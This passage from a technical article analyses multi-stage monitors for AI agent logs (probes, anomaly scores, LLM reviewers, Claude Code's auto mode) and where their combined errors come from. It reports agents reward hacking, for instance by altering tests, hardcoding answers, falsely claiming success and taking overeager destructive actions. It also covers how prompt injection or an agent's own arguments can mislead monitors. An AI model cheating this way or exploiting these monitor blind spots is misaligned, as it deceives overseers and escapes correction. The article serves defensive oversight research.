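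Activations are hard to get because ordinary logs contain only text, and companies that sell access to a model rarely expose its activations. Saving them also takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, 4,096 activations take up 8 kilobytes per token, so a single layer's activations for the 13-million-token research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined would fill about 100 gigabytes. Computing the probe's score while the agent runs and logging only that score is more practical, but anyone who later improves the probe has to run the model over the old logs again.

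*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with other cheap filters on the same coding runs. The agent, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had up to three turns to solve a programming-contest problem and was told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". A GPT-5.4 judge labelled the shortcuts, such as altered tests and hardcoded answers. The AUCs below compare only runs on the same problem, so a filter can't score higher just by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on.

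| Filter | AUC | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word frequencies in the final files | 0.953 | 0.75 ms |
| 22 hand-picked features of the final code and tests | 0.985 | 1.2 ms |
| CodeBERT, a small encoder for code | 0.969 | 11 ms |
| The 8-billion-parameter model, prompted as a judge | 0.785 | 36 ms |
| Best single probe | 0.987 | 3.2 ms |
| Probes and hand-picked features together | 0.997 | 8.4 ms |

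The prompted model was the slowest and least accurate, and nearly all its errors were on problems where the agent could edit the tests. Hand-picked features did almost as well as the best probe, partly because altered tests are easy to detect by comparing files. The judge that produced the labels was also given part of this comparison, which favours the features. Combining the features with the probe helped because the features were better at detecting edited tests and the probe was better when the agent could change only its solution. Jiang and colleagues had to ask for shortcuts to get enough of them, and their three-turn logs were very short.

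### Short signals in long logs

A probe produces one score per token, but a filter needs one score per segment or trajectory. Combining the token scores into one is called pooling, and the choice of pooling method matters more as logs get longer.

The simplest method averages the activations over all tokens and applies the probe once. Suppose w · h + b is −4 for ordinary tokens and +4 for the 20 tokens in which an agent decides to fake a result. In a log of 40 tokens, the average of w · h + b is 0, so the score σ(0) is 0.5.

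In a log of 100,000 tokens, the average is −4 + (20 × 8) / 100,000 = −3.9984. The score is then 0.01801, compared with 0.01799 for a log with no faked result. Ordinary differences between tasks would be much larger than this gap.

An exponential moving average avoids this. It goes through the token scores in order and updates a running value:

m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1)

With α = 0.5, each new token counts for half of the running value m, and the influence of older tokens halves at every step. In the example, ordinary tokens score 0.018 and suspicious ones 0.982. The running value rises from 0.018 to 0.50 at the first suspicious token, then to 0.74, 0.86 and 0.92, and reaches 0.98 before the 20 tokens end. It later falls, but the filter keeps the maximum of 0.98, whatever the length of the log.

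| Length of log | Score from averaging | Maximum of moving average |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 tokens | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.021 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| Any length, nothing suspicious | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer log has more chances to contain a false spike. If harmless text produces one spike per 100,000 tokens on average, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token logs will contain at least one, compared with about 63% of harmless 100,000-token logs.

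Both problems appeared when Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code.

| Pooling method | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
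| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average with maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The ten-token version also used a more complex probe, so pooling may not explain all of its advantage. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. A smaller effect appears in much shorter texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements in model answers, reports that in one model, taking the maximum beat averaging by 8 AUC points with a length limit of 256 tokens and by 12 points with a limit of 1,024.

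Belenky and colleagues' encoder averages over its input and accepts at most 4,096 tokens. A team could split a longer log into windows and score each one, but the 13-million-token run would need about 3,200 windows. If the encoder flagged 5% of harmless windows, it would produce about 160 false flags on that run alone.

### Probes and retrained layers as first stages

Anthropic tested several cheap first-stage filters. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained these filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers from smaller models that cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run as the main model.

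The probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest of these classifiers. When the same trained probe instead used the maximum of a moving average at test time, its performance fell between that of the classifiers with 2% and 9% compute overhead. The researchers also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer to label prompts as harmful or not. The copy reuses the main model's results from all the earlier layers, so only one layer has to run again. It performed about as well as the classifier with 25% overhead, and retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve on it.

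They then used each small model as a filter in front of a classifier as large as the main model. With either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the filter, the two stages together used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, with little loss in performance. Some combinations did slightly better than the large classifier, because the two models made different errors. They calculated the compute savings from illustrative figures (0.1% of the main model's compute for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer), because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

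Applying these results to agent logs requires caution. The classifiers were tested on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, and had no access to the model's replies. A harmful request is usually somewhere in the prompt, but an agent's misbehaviour may show only when a reviewer compares an action with a much earlier instruction. The tests also did not include attacks adapted to these classifiers, since the people who wrote the jailbreaks were attacking other ones.

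In the 2026 follow-up, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade whose first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage. It escalated only about 10% of traffic but accounted for 77% of the total compute, because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe cut the whole system's compute about eightfold. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system used about a fortieth as much compute as one large classifier reading everything. This time people also attacked the system directly, and they found one serious weakness in roughly 1,700 hours.

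Google has also deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that passed only uncertain cases to a language model made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Both companies' systems look for dangerous requests or answers, so neither result measures how well a probe detects an agent cheating on its task.

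### Small language models and unfamiliar logs

A team that has only the text of a log can use a guard model, a small language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes guard models trained on agent trajectories. The version with 4 billion parameters labelled 92.2% of trajectories correctly on the R-Judge benchmark but 72.4% on ATBench. For a version with 0.8 billion parameters, the figures were 75.7% and 60.3%.

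The team can also run the log through an open model and put a probe on that model's activations. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter model. This method saves much less compute than a probe on the agent itself because it needs a full pass through the open model, but that model doesn't have to generate an answer. The method took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 53 and 215 for two guard models of the same size.

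A model's activations can also contain information that its answer lacks. Jiao and Anderson built pairs of trajectories that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In one trajectory of each pair, missing information in the description made the call unsafe. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe trajectory the higher score, but scores read from the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly.

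The gains shrank on unfamiliar data. Jiao and Anderson measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. After training on parts of six benchmarks, their probe scored 80.7 on the remaining parts, while the best guard model scored 62.3. When they tested on each benchmark after leaving it out of training, the probe scored 62.6 and the guard model 61.1. StepShield's regular expressions had a similar problem with new incident patterns. A team should therefore choose the threshold on logs from its own agents, and test again when the tasks or the agent model changes.

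### Surprise at the next event

An anomaly score measures how unusual a sequence of actions is compared with past logs, so it needs no examples of misbehaviour. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes next-event prediction as an established way to find anomalies in computer logs, and uses two such systems, DeepLog and LogBERT, as baselines for agents.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a very simple predictor. They reduce each log entry to one of a few dozen symbols, such as "search", "edit" or "run", and count how often each symbol follows each other symbol. If action a followed action q in C of n cases, and there are k symbols in all, then

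P(a | q) = (C + 1) / (n + k)

surprise = −log₂ P(a | q)

Adding 1 to every count keeps the probability of a new combination above zero. Suppose past logs contain 1,000 edits and ten distinct symbols, and the agent ran the tests after 700 of those edits. Running the tests after an edit then has a probability of 701/1,010 and a surprise of 0.5 bits. An action that never followed an edit has a probability of 1/1,010 and a surprise of 10 bits.

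Averaging dilutes a single surprising event, as it does with probes. In a run of 100 steps, one 10-bit event raises the average surprise only from about 0.5 to 0.6 bits, so Cho and colleagues also record the maximum. Building the table took at most 110 milliseconds on each of their twelve datasets, and scoring a run took at most 0.015 milliseconds, far less than any of the neural filters took.

A classifier that used these scores reached an AUC of 0.894 on ATBench, which has safety labels, and 0.799 at predicting which runs of a coding agent would fail. Those figures overstate what surprise can do alone, because the classifier learned from labelled runs and also used other features, such as message lengths and error rates. Predicting failure is also different from detecting cheating, since a run that cheats successfully may count as a pass.

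The invoice run shows the main limitation of anomaly scores. It would get a low score because programmers alternate between running tests and editing files all day. Separate symbols for editing code and editing tests would help only a little, because test edits are common too. An agent that uses a new tool for a legitimate reason would get a high score. An anomaly score is better for finding unfamiliar behaviour, such as a coding agent suddenly sending email, than for finding a common kind of cheating.

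## How the errors of the stages combine

In the simplest cascade, a segment triggers an alert only if every stage flags it. Each stage then removes some false alarms but also misses some real problems.

### Multiplying the rates

Suppose the filter escalates a share r₁ of the real problems, and the reviewer confirms a share r₂ of the real problems that reach it. The share of all real problems that the cascade catches, its overall recall, is

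R = r₁ × r₂

If the filter escalates a share f₁ of the harmless segments and the reviewer wrongly confirms a share f₂ of those, the overall false-positive rate is

F = f₁ × f₂

In the running example, 100 of the million segments logged each day contain real problems. The filter has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, so it sends the reviewer 90 problems and 99,990 harmless segments. If the reviewer confirms 90% of those problems and 5% of the harmless segments, the day's alerts contain 81 problems and about 5,000 false alarms.

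Since r₂ can't be more than 1, R can't be more than r₁. A perfect reviewer would catch 90 problems instead of 81, but it would still miss the ten that the filter dropped. Using a stronger model for review or adding a third stage after it wouldn't find them either.

The rates r₂ and f₂ describe the reviewer's work on escalated segments only. A test on ordinary segments may give very different numbers.

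### Ten stages in a face detector

These formulas come from work on finding faces in photographs. In *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, Viola and Jones (2001) built a program that slides a window over an image at many positions and sizes and decides each time whether it contains a face. One of their test sets had 507 faces and 75 million windows, so faces were even rarer than problems are in the running example. Their example has ten stages, each with 99% recall and a 30% false-positive rate on what it receives. The last column below adds the result for 90% recall per stage.

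| Stages | False-positive rate | Recall at 99% per stage | Recall at 90% per stage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 98% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 95% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 90% | 35% |

A stage can be very bad at rejecting windows without faces and still be useful if it misses almost no faces. In the running example, ten stages like those of Viola and Jones would catch 90 of the 100 problems and raise about six false alerts a day.

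Keeping the false-positive rate at 30% is hard in the later stages, because each one receives only the windows that every earlier stage accepted. Viola and Jones found that, at the same recall, later stages have higher false-positive rates. They trained each new stage on the false alarms of the existing cascade and made the later stages much larger. In the finished 32-stage detector, the first stage uses two features, which compare the brightness of a few rectangles, and each of the last twenty stages uses 200. While building each stage, they measured the whole cascade's recall on a separate set of images instead of predicting it by multiplication. They then lowered the new stage's threshold until the cascade's recall met the target.

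The main gain was speed, since a cascade of ten classifiers with 20 features each was almost ten times as fast as a single classifier with 200 features and about as accurate. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, the later journal version of the work, adds that the last stages can learn from the 10,000 hardest non-faces in a pool of hundreds of millions, which is far more than a single classifier could train on. A team that reviews agent logs could do something similar by testing its reviewer's prompt on the filter's false flags.

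### When the stages make the same mistakes

It is tempting to test the filter and the reviewer separately, each on all segments, and multiply the results. That works only if their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Suppose that each has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate when it reads everything. Depending on how their errors overlap, the cascade could do any of the following:

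| Overlap of errors | Problems caught, of 100 | False alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No shared errors | 80 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 81 | 9,999 |
| Identical errors | 90 | 99,990 |

Overlap between the stages' errors slightly improves recall, because a problem that both stages would miss is lost only once. But it can greatly increase the false-positive rate, because the reviewer repeats the filter's false alarms. If the errors are identical, review adds cost without correcting any of the filter's mistakes.

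Even a moderate cause of overlap has a large effect. Say that one harmless segment in ten looks suspicious, such as a legitimate test edit or the deletion of a build folder. Each stage wrongly flags 91% of these and 1% of the other harmless segments, which again makes 10% overall. Within each group the errors are independent. The share of harmless segments that pass both stages is then

F = 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 8.3%

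That is about 83,000 false alerts a day, compared with the 10,000 that simple multiplication would give. The reviewer clears 90% of harmless segments overall but only 17% of the ones the filter escalates. To predict how a cascade will perform, a team needs to measure the reviewer on the segments that its own filter escalates.

Errors also overlap when both stages lack the same piece of information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a user who asks a coding agent to remove build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what this command deletes. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in another the source code and the project's history. A stage that reads only the request and the command cannot tell these cases apart, and neither can a second stage that reads the same text.

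Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code in the tool that the command runs. If every stage of a cascade reads only the request and the command, then no matter how many stages there are, the cascade's recall on the dangerous tasks has to equal its false-positive rate on the twins, apart from chance variation in a model's answers.

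Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed-off copy of the workspace, gives an LLM a short report of what the command did, and then keeps or reverses the changes. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The tasks suit Caper because Wu and colleagues designed them so that reading the command alone would not reveal the harm. The gap was smaller on SABER, a benchmark with more varied kinds of harm (6.7% with Caper against 14.8% to 21.2%).

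People review logs after a run, when the effects have already happened, so they don't need a trial run to see them. A reviewer that gets the list of changed files would probably correct more of a command filter's errors than one that rereads the same command more carefully.

### How a weak filter can improve a strong reviewer

A filter is meant to save money and usually lowers recall, but it can also improve the results. Suppose that a strong reviewer reading all million segments would catch 95 of the 100 problems, with a false-positive rate of 1%, or 9,999 false alerts. Now add a very permissive filter before the reviewer, with 99% recall and a 50% false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the cascade catches 94 problems, one fewer than the reviewer alone, and raises about 5,000 false alerts, half as many. The team could then lower the reviewer's threshold slightly to catch that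 problem too, and might still get fewer false alerts than it would without the filter.

This works only if the filter clears a larger share of the reviewer's false alarms than of the reviewer's correct flags. The filter does not have to be a good classifier in general. It would help much less in the example with suspicious-looking segments, because both stages wrongly flag the same harmless segments.

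Some cascades in the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues slightly outperformed the large classifier alone because, at a low enough threshold, the weak model screened out many more inputs that the large classifier would have flagged wrongly than inputs it would have flagged correctly. They warn that the improvement may disappear if people look for prompts that the filter reliably clears.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to an LLM, and averaged the probe and LLM scores. The LLM can raise a score as well as lower it, so the rule that every stage must agree doesn't apply.

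Combining the probe with an LLM worked better than using either alone for every LLM shown in the main comparison except the strongest, Llama 3.3 70B. A retrained 8-billion-parameter model did as well when it read only the 40% of conversations that the probe was least sure about as when it read all of them without the probe. Even a retrained 1-billion-parameter model, which was worse than the probe, improved the probe's results. But when the researchers only prompted that small model, without retraining it, adding its scores made the results much worse, because a second model whose scores are mostly noise doesn't help even if it makes different mistakes.

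More review can also increase errors. When Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with an LLM, the error rate was lowest when a certain share of cases was passed on, and it rose when more were. Beyond that point, the LLM presumably overturned more correct verdicts than wrong ones. The margins of error were wide, so the exact share that works best is uncertain.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the check that Claude Code runs on an agent's actions before they execute. Anthropic's account from March 2026 gives error rates both for its fast filter and for the filter and reviewer together, which is rare for a system in everyday use. An action can pass through four steps:

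| Step | What it handles | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and actions that the user has always allowed | Clear |
| In-project rule | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | Clear |
| One-token filter | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and files outside the project | Clear or escalate |
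| Reasoning stage | Actions that the one-token filter flagged | Clear or block |

The allowlist and the in-project rule cap recall, as any other filter does. Auto mode therefore suspends some permissions that users set up for convenience, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. The in-project rule still applies, so improving the later steps would not catch the invoice agent's altered test.

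The one-token filter and the reasoning stage used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same input except for the final instruction, which was to be cautious in the filter and to think carefully in the reasoning stage. Because of the shared input, the system can reuse most of the filter's computation, so the reasoning stage needs less new computation.

Anthropic tested the system on real tool calls by its employees' agents, real "overeager" actions (in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised), and synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. The last row of this table follows from the other two.

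| | False positives (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-token filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning stage, on what it received | 4.7% | 11% | 4.0% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false flags. It also cleared 11% of the correct ones, which raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The reasoning stage can only remove flags, so every correct flag it clears increases that share.

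The size of the rise is much less certain. The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The two miss rates differ by only five or six actions. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this test set, which probably makes its miss rate look better than it would on new cases.

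In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. This may be a weakness of careful reasoning in particular, because a stage that searches for reasons to clear an action can accept bad ones. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

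Applied to the running example, these rates give the following:

| | Real problems, of 100 | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the one-token filter | 93 | 84,992 | 0.11% |
| After the reasoning stage | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |

Given the confidence interval, the 83 could be from about 70 to 91. There are still 48 false alerts for each real problem. This is tolerable in auto mode, where a false alert usually makes the agent retry once. Checking the alerts by hand, at a minute each, would take eight or nine people a full working day.

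A third stage would almost certainly clear far fewer than 95% of the remaining false flags unless it had new evidence, because a model with the same information would already have reasoned carefully about them and failed to clear them. If the third stage were as good as the reasoning stage, multiplying the rates would give 74 problems and about 190 false alerts, a precision of 28%.

Later changes to auto mode did give the classifier more evidence. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had hardened the classifier against synthetic attacks, mainly by adding context, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The synthetic attacks were harsher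 than ordinary agent behaviour, so the 7% can't replace the 17%.

### A first stage that can confirm

In auto mode, only the last stage can block an action. The hybrid monitor in StepShield works differently, because its 847 regular expressions can confirm a violation without asking the LLM judge. If the filter confirms a share c of the real problems and escalates a share e, and confirms a share c′ of the harmless segments and escalates a share e′, the formulas become

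R = c + e × r₂

F = c′ + e′ × f₂

The reviewer doesn't affect c′, the share of harmless segments that the filter confirms on its own, so the false-positive rate can't fall below c′ however good the reviewer is.

Felicia and colleagues tested the hybrid on the same 108 bad and 108 clean runs as the other monitors. It had a recall of 75.9% and a false-positive rate of 44.4%, compared with 95.4% and 5.6% for the judge alone. The table gives these results as numbers of runs. "In time" means the first flag came on the first bad step or one of the next three.

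| Monitor | Bad runs caught | Caught in time | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM judge alone | 103 | 92 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 82 | 33 | 48 |
| Regular expressions alone | 93 | 21 | 84 |

If the judge gave each step the same verdict in both set-ups, it can account for at most six of the hybrid's 48 false alarms, and the regular expressions must have confirmed at least 42. With 13 steps in a run and independent errors, wrongly confirming just under 4% of harmless steps would be enough to flag 42 of the 108 clean runs.

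The regular expressions also cleared too many steps. The hybrid missed 26 bad runs and the judge alone missed five, so in at least 21 runs the regular expressions must have cleared every step that the judge would have flagged. The hybrid caught fewer bad runs than the regular expressions did alone. The judge probably rejected some weak matches on harmless steps in bad runs, which had counted as catches when there was no judge to check them.

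On runs from the incident patterns that the researchers had used to develop the rules, the hybrid instead raised fewer false alarms than the judge, flagging 25.8% of clean runs compared with the judge's 36.4%.

Removing the filter's power to confirm alerts would fix one of the two problems. Every alert would then need the judge's agreement, so at most six clean runs would be flagged, but the judge would be called more often. The 21 lost runs would still be missed until the team lowered the score below which the filter clears a step. A filter should be able to confirm alerts only if its confirmations are about as reliable as those of the reviewer it bypasses, and the regular expressions were far less reliable than that.

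### One threshold or an uncertain band

A filter with a single threshold clears everything below it and escalates everything above it. A filter with an uncertain band, like the one in StepShield's hybrid, has two thresholds and escalates only the segments that score between them. Kramár and colleagues describe this as the general form of a cascade, and a single threshold is the special case in which the upper threshold is too high for any score to reach.

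A band seems more efficient because the reviewer spends time on cases where the filter's score is inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement on their single threshold. They note that with a high single threshold, the cascade can do worse than the filter alone, because it treats everything it doesn't escalate as harmless.

The meaning of a high score depends on the base rate. If a filter's scores are accurate probabilities on a test set in which half of the segments are bad, a score of 0.99 means that the evidence has raised the odds of a bad segment from 1:1 to 99:1. In the running example, the odds start at 1:9,999, and the same evidence raises them only to about 1:101, so a segment that scores 0.99 has about a 1% chance of being a real problem.

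At this base rate, an upper threshold would have to be extremely strict to work. To confirm 30 of the 100 problems with half of its confirmations correct, the filter could wrongly confirm only 30 of the 999,900 harmless segments, or 0.003%. Even then, the reviewer would have only 60 fewer segments to read out of about 100,000. A single threshold is therefore better for reviewing rare problems after the fact. An upper threshold makes more sense where problems are common, or where a check must block a command before a slower reviewer could answer.

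Which segments fall in the middle of the score ranking depends on how common problems are. Half of the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes, so those near the median score were the doubtful ones. If only one segment in 10,000 is bad, the median segment is an ordinary harmless one, and a reviewer that reads the middle of the ranking would read mostly harmless segments. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their method for deployment, where the probe's purpose would be to flag high-stakes conversations for further processing.

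The best thresholds also depend on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss rate, which suits a system that refuses users' requests. A team whose filter only sends segments to another model would want to weight misses much more heavily than false positives.

A cascade can keep a single threshold and still use the filter's confidence by combining its score with the reviewer's. Suppose a segment's filter score is 20 times as common among real problems as among harmless segments, and its reviewer score is 500 times as common. If the two stages' errors are independent, the scores together multiply the odds of a real problem by 10,000, raising them from 1 in 10,000 to about even. If the errors are correlated, this calculation counts the same evidence twice and overstates it. The reviewer's factor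 should therefore be estimated from escalated segments with similar filter scores.

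## What the costly reviewer is shown and how often it is right

A filter flags one step, but a reviewer often can't judge that step alone. In step 5 of the invoice log, the agent restores one file and edits another, which could be ordinary work. Step 4 shows that the agent's fix had just broken three tests, and the instruction shows that the user wanted a bug fixed in `invoice.py`. With both, the reviewer can tell that the agent changed the test and left the bug in place.

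### From a flagged step to a segment

A program can widen each flagged step into a window by adding a fixed number of steps before and after it. Windows around nearby flags can overlap, so the program sorts the windows by their first step and joins any window that starts before the previous one ends. If a filter flags steps 40, 43 and 60, and the program adds five earlier steps and one later step to each, the windows are 35–41, 38–44 and 55–61. The first two merge into 35–44, so the reviewer reads 17 steps in two segments instead of 21 steps in three. Merging also avoids separate verdicts on what may be a single incident.

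Adding the steps before each flag can undo much of the filter's reduction in reading. Suppose a filter flags 10% of steps at random and the program adds the five steps before each flag. A step goes unread only if the filter flags neither it nor any of the next five, which has a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%. The reviewer therefore reads 47% of the log, or the equivalent of 60% if the program doesn't merge overlapping excerpts. If the filter flags 1% of steps, the reviewer reads about 6% with or without merging. Real flags tend to cluster, which lowers these shares.

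Some text, such as the user's instruction, belongs in every segment, however far it is from the flag. In a review after the run, so does the agent's final message. The agent that Zhang describes deleted a failing Go test, but the serious part was that its final message reported a successful conversion.

Felicia and colleagues tested how much context helps an LLM judge, using the 639 bad runs in StepShield's larger set of paired runs. The judge received the current step alone or with three, five or all of the earlier steps. The Early Intervention Rate covers only the bad runs the judge flagged, so the table also includes that rate multiplied by recall, which is the share of all bad runs caught in time.

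| Earlier steps included | Early Intervention Rate | Recall | Bad runs caught in time | Time per verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.52 | 58% | 30% | 510 ms |
| 3 | 0.56 | 60% | 34% | 620 ms |
| 5 | 0.59 | 62% | 37% | 710 ms |
| All | 0.55 | 60% | 33% | 850 ms |

Felicia and colleagues conclude that five steps of context is the best setting, because irrelevant early steps dilute the signal. The evidence that some context beats none is fairly good, but the evidence for a peak at five is weaker. The gap between showing five steps and showing all of them is about 23 of the 639 runs, and part of that could be chance. No run had more than 20 steps, so the reviewer never saw more than 19 earlier ones. The test therefore doesn't establish that five is the best number for a run with 500 tool calls, although the dilution would presumably be worse there.

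The judge did worse on longer runs, with an Early Intervention Rate of 0.71 on runs of three to eight steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. This may be mostly because longer runs have more harmless steps on which a judge can raise its first flag too early, rather than because they contain more text. StepShield also simulates a check before execution, so the judge was never shown the steps after the flag, whereas a review after the run can include them.

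### Harm spread over many steps

Widening what the reviewer sees helps only if the filter has flagged something. Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow test suite. At step 12, it points the project's settings at the live database to check a column name and does not change them back. At step 47, it runs the tests, which empty every table before they start. Editing settings and running tests are both routine, so a filter that scores one step at a time clears both steps and the reviewer never sees the case. An effect rule that counted the rows in the database would catch the deletion.

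A filter can add up the evidence from steps that are each slightly suspicious. If each of eight steps is twice as common in bad runs as in harmless ones, none would pass a 20-fold threshold alone. If the steps are independent, the eight together are 2⁸ = 256 times as common in bad runs, which is enough to escalate the whole run. Steps that are more typical of harmless runs have to lower the total, or nearly every long log would pass the threshold.

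Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, studied how cheating develops over a run. They labelled 456 runs, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks, and found reward hacking in 314 of them. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. In 110 of the 419 episodes of cheating, the agent started with one weakness in the benchmark and got its reward through a different one. A segment of the log built around the use of one weakness could easily leave out the other.

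In two runs that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the agents cheated without breaking any structural rule. They wrote only files that the task asked for or that they needed for their own work, and the cheating was in the files' contents. An LLM auditor identified both cases from the submitted work, the edit history and a statement of what the task was meant to test, a statement that no window of steps would have replaced.

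It therefore makes sense to widen a segment to include linked steps as well as nearby ones. If an agent runs a script, the segment should include the step that wrote it, even if that was a hundred steps earlier. Anthropic builds this into the instructions for auto mode's classifier. The classifier has to judge the contents of a program that an agent writes to a file and then runs, and it has to treat several commands joined on one line as a single action.

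Sub-agents complicate this further because the lead agent's instruction appears in a sub-agent's log where the user's would, so whatever the lead agent asked for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the lead agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. It checks again when the results come back, this time looking at the sub-agent's full list of actions. In the research run with 79 sub-agents, a reviewer who received a segment from one of them without the user's original instruction could not have told whether the user wanted the work done.

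### Why auto mode withholds the agent's own words

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and descriptions of its tool calls, as well as the tools' output.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes tool output mainly to protect the classifier from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect an agent that reads it. A separate probe scans tool output for such instructions before the agent reads it.

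Anthropic also tried other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse on its test set of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't publish numbers for these comparisons, and the test set had only 52 actions.

Anthropic openly accepts that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Short replies are probably a problem too. "Yes, do that" is clear consent if the agent has just asked about one specific deletion, but without seeing the question, the classifier can't tell what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier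 misjudged consent, though Anthropic doesn't attribute these misses to the missing text.

There is other evidence that an agent's account can mislead a judge. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, read the reasoning of LLM judges that had missed reward hacking. Some judges had cleared a run because the user accepted the result without noticing the hack, and others because the agent was open about what it was doing. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote a similar warning from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts after a hack by a swarm of agents, and found that the model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

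On the other hand, Belenky and colleagues' encoder lost most of its recall without the reasoning text, and the LLM judge that Bercovich and colleagues tested also did worse. The results probably differ because of what the agents write. An agent that is knowingly cheating often says so in its reasoning, as in step 5 of the invoice log, while an overeager agent believes that it is helping and sincerely argues for the action. Anthropic calls monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning complementary, since each can catch cases that the other misses. A team with the money for two readings could run one with the agent's words and one without, and escalate if either flags a problem.

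OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review, which does a similar job in Codex. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer is a second agent that receives a shortened transcript. The transcript includes the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does.

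No published test compares the two kinds of input on the same agent. Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without any protection, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the result mostly reflects differences between the agents.

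### How often LLM judges are right

TRACE, a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, contains 517 coding trajectories, of which 268 show reward hacking and 249 are clean. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared ten.

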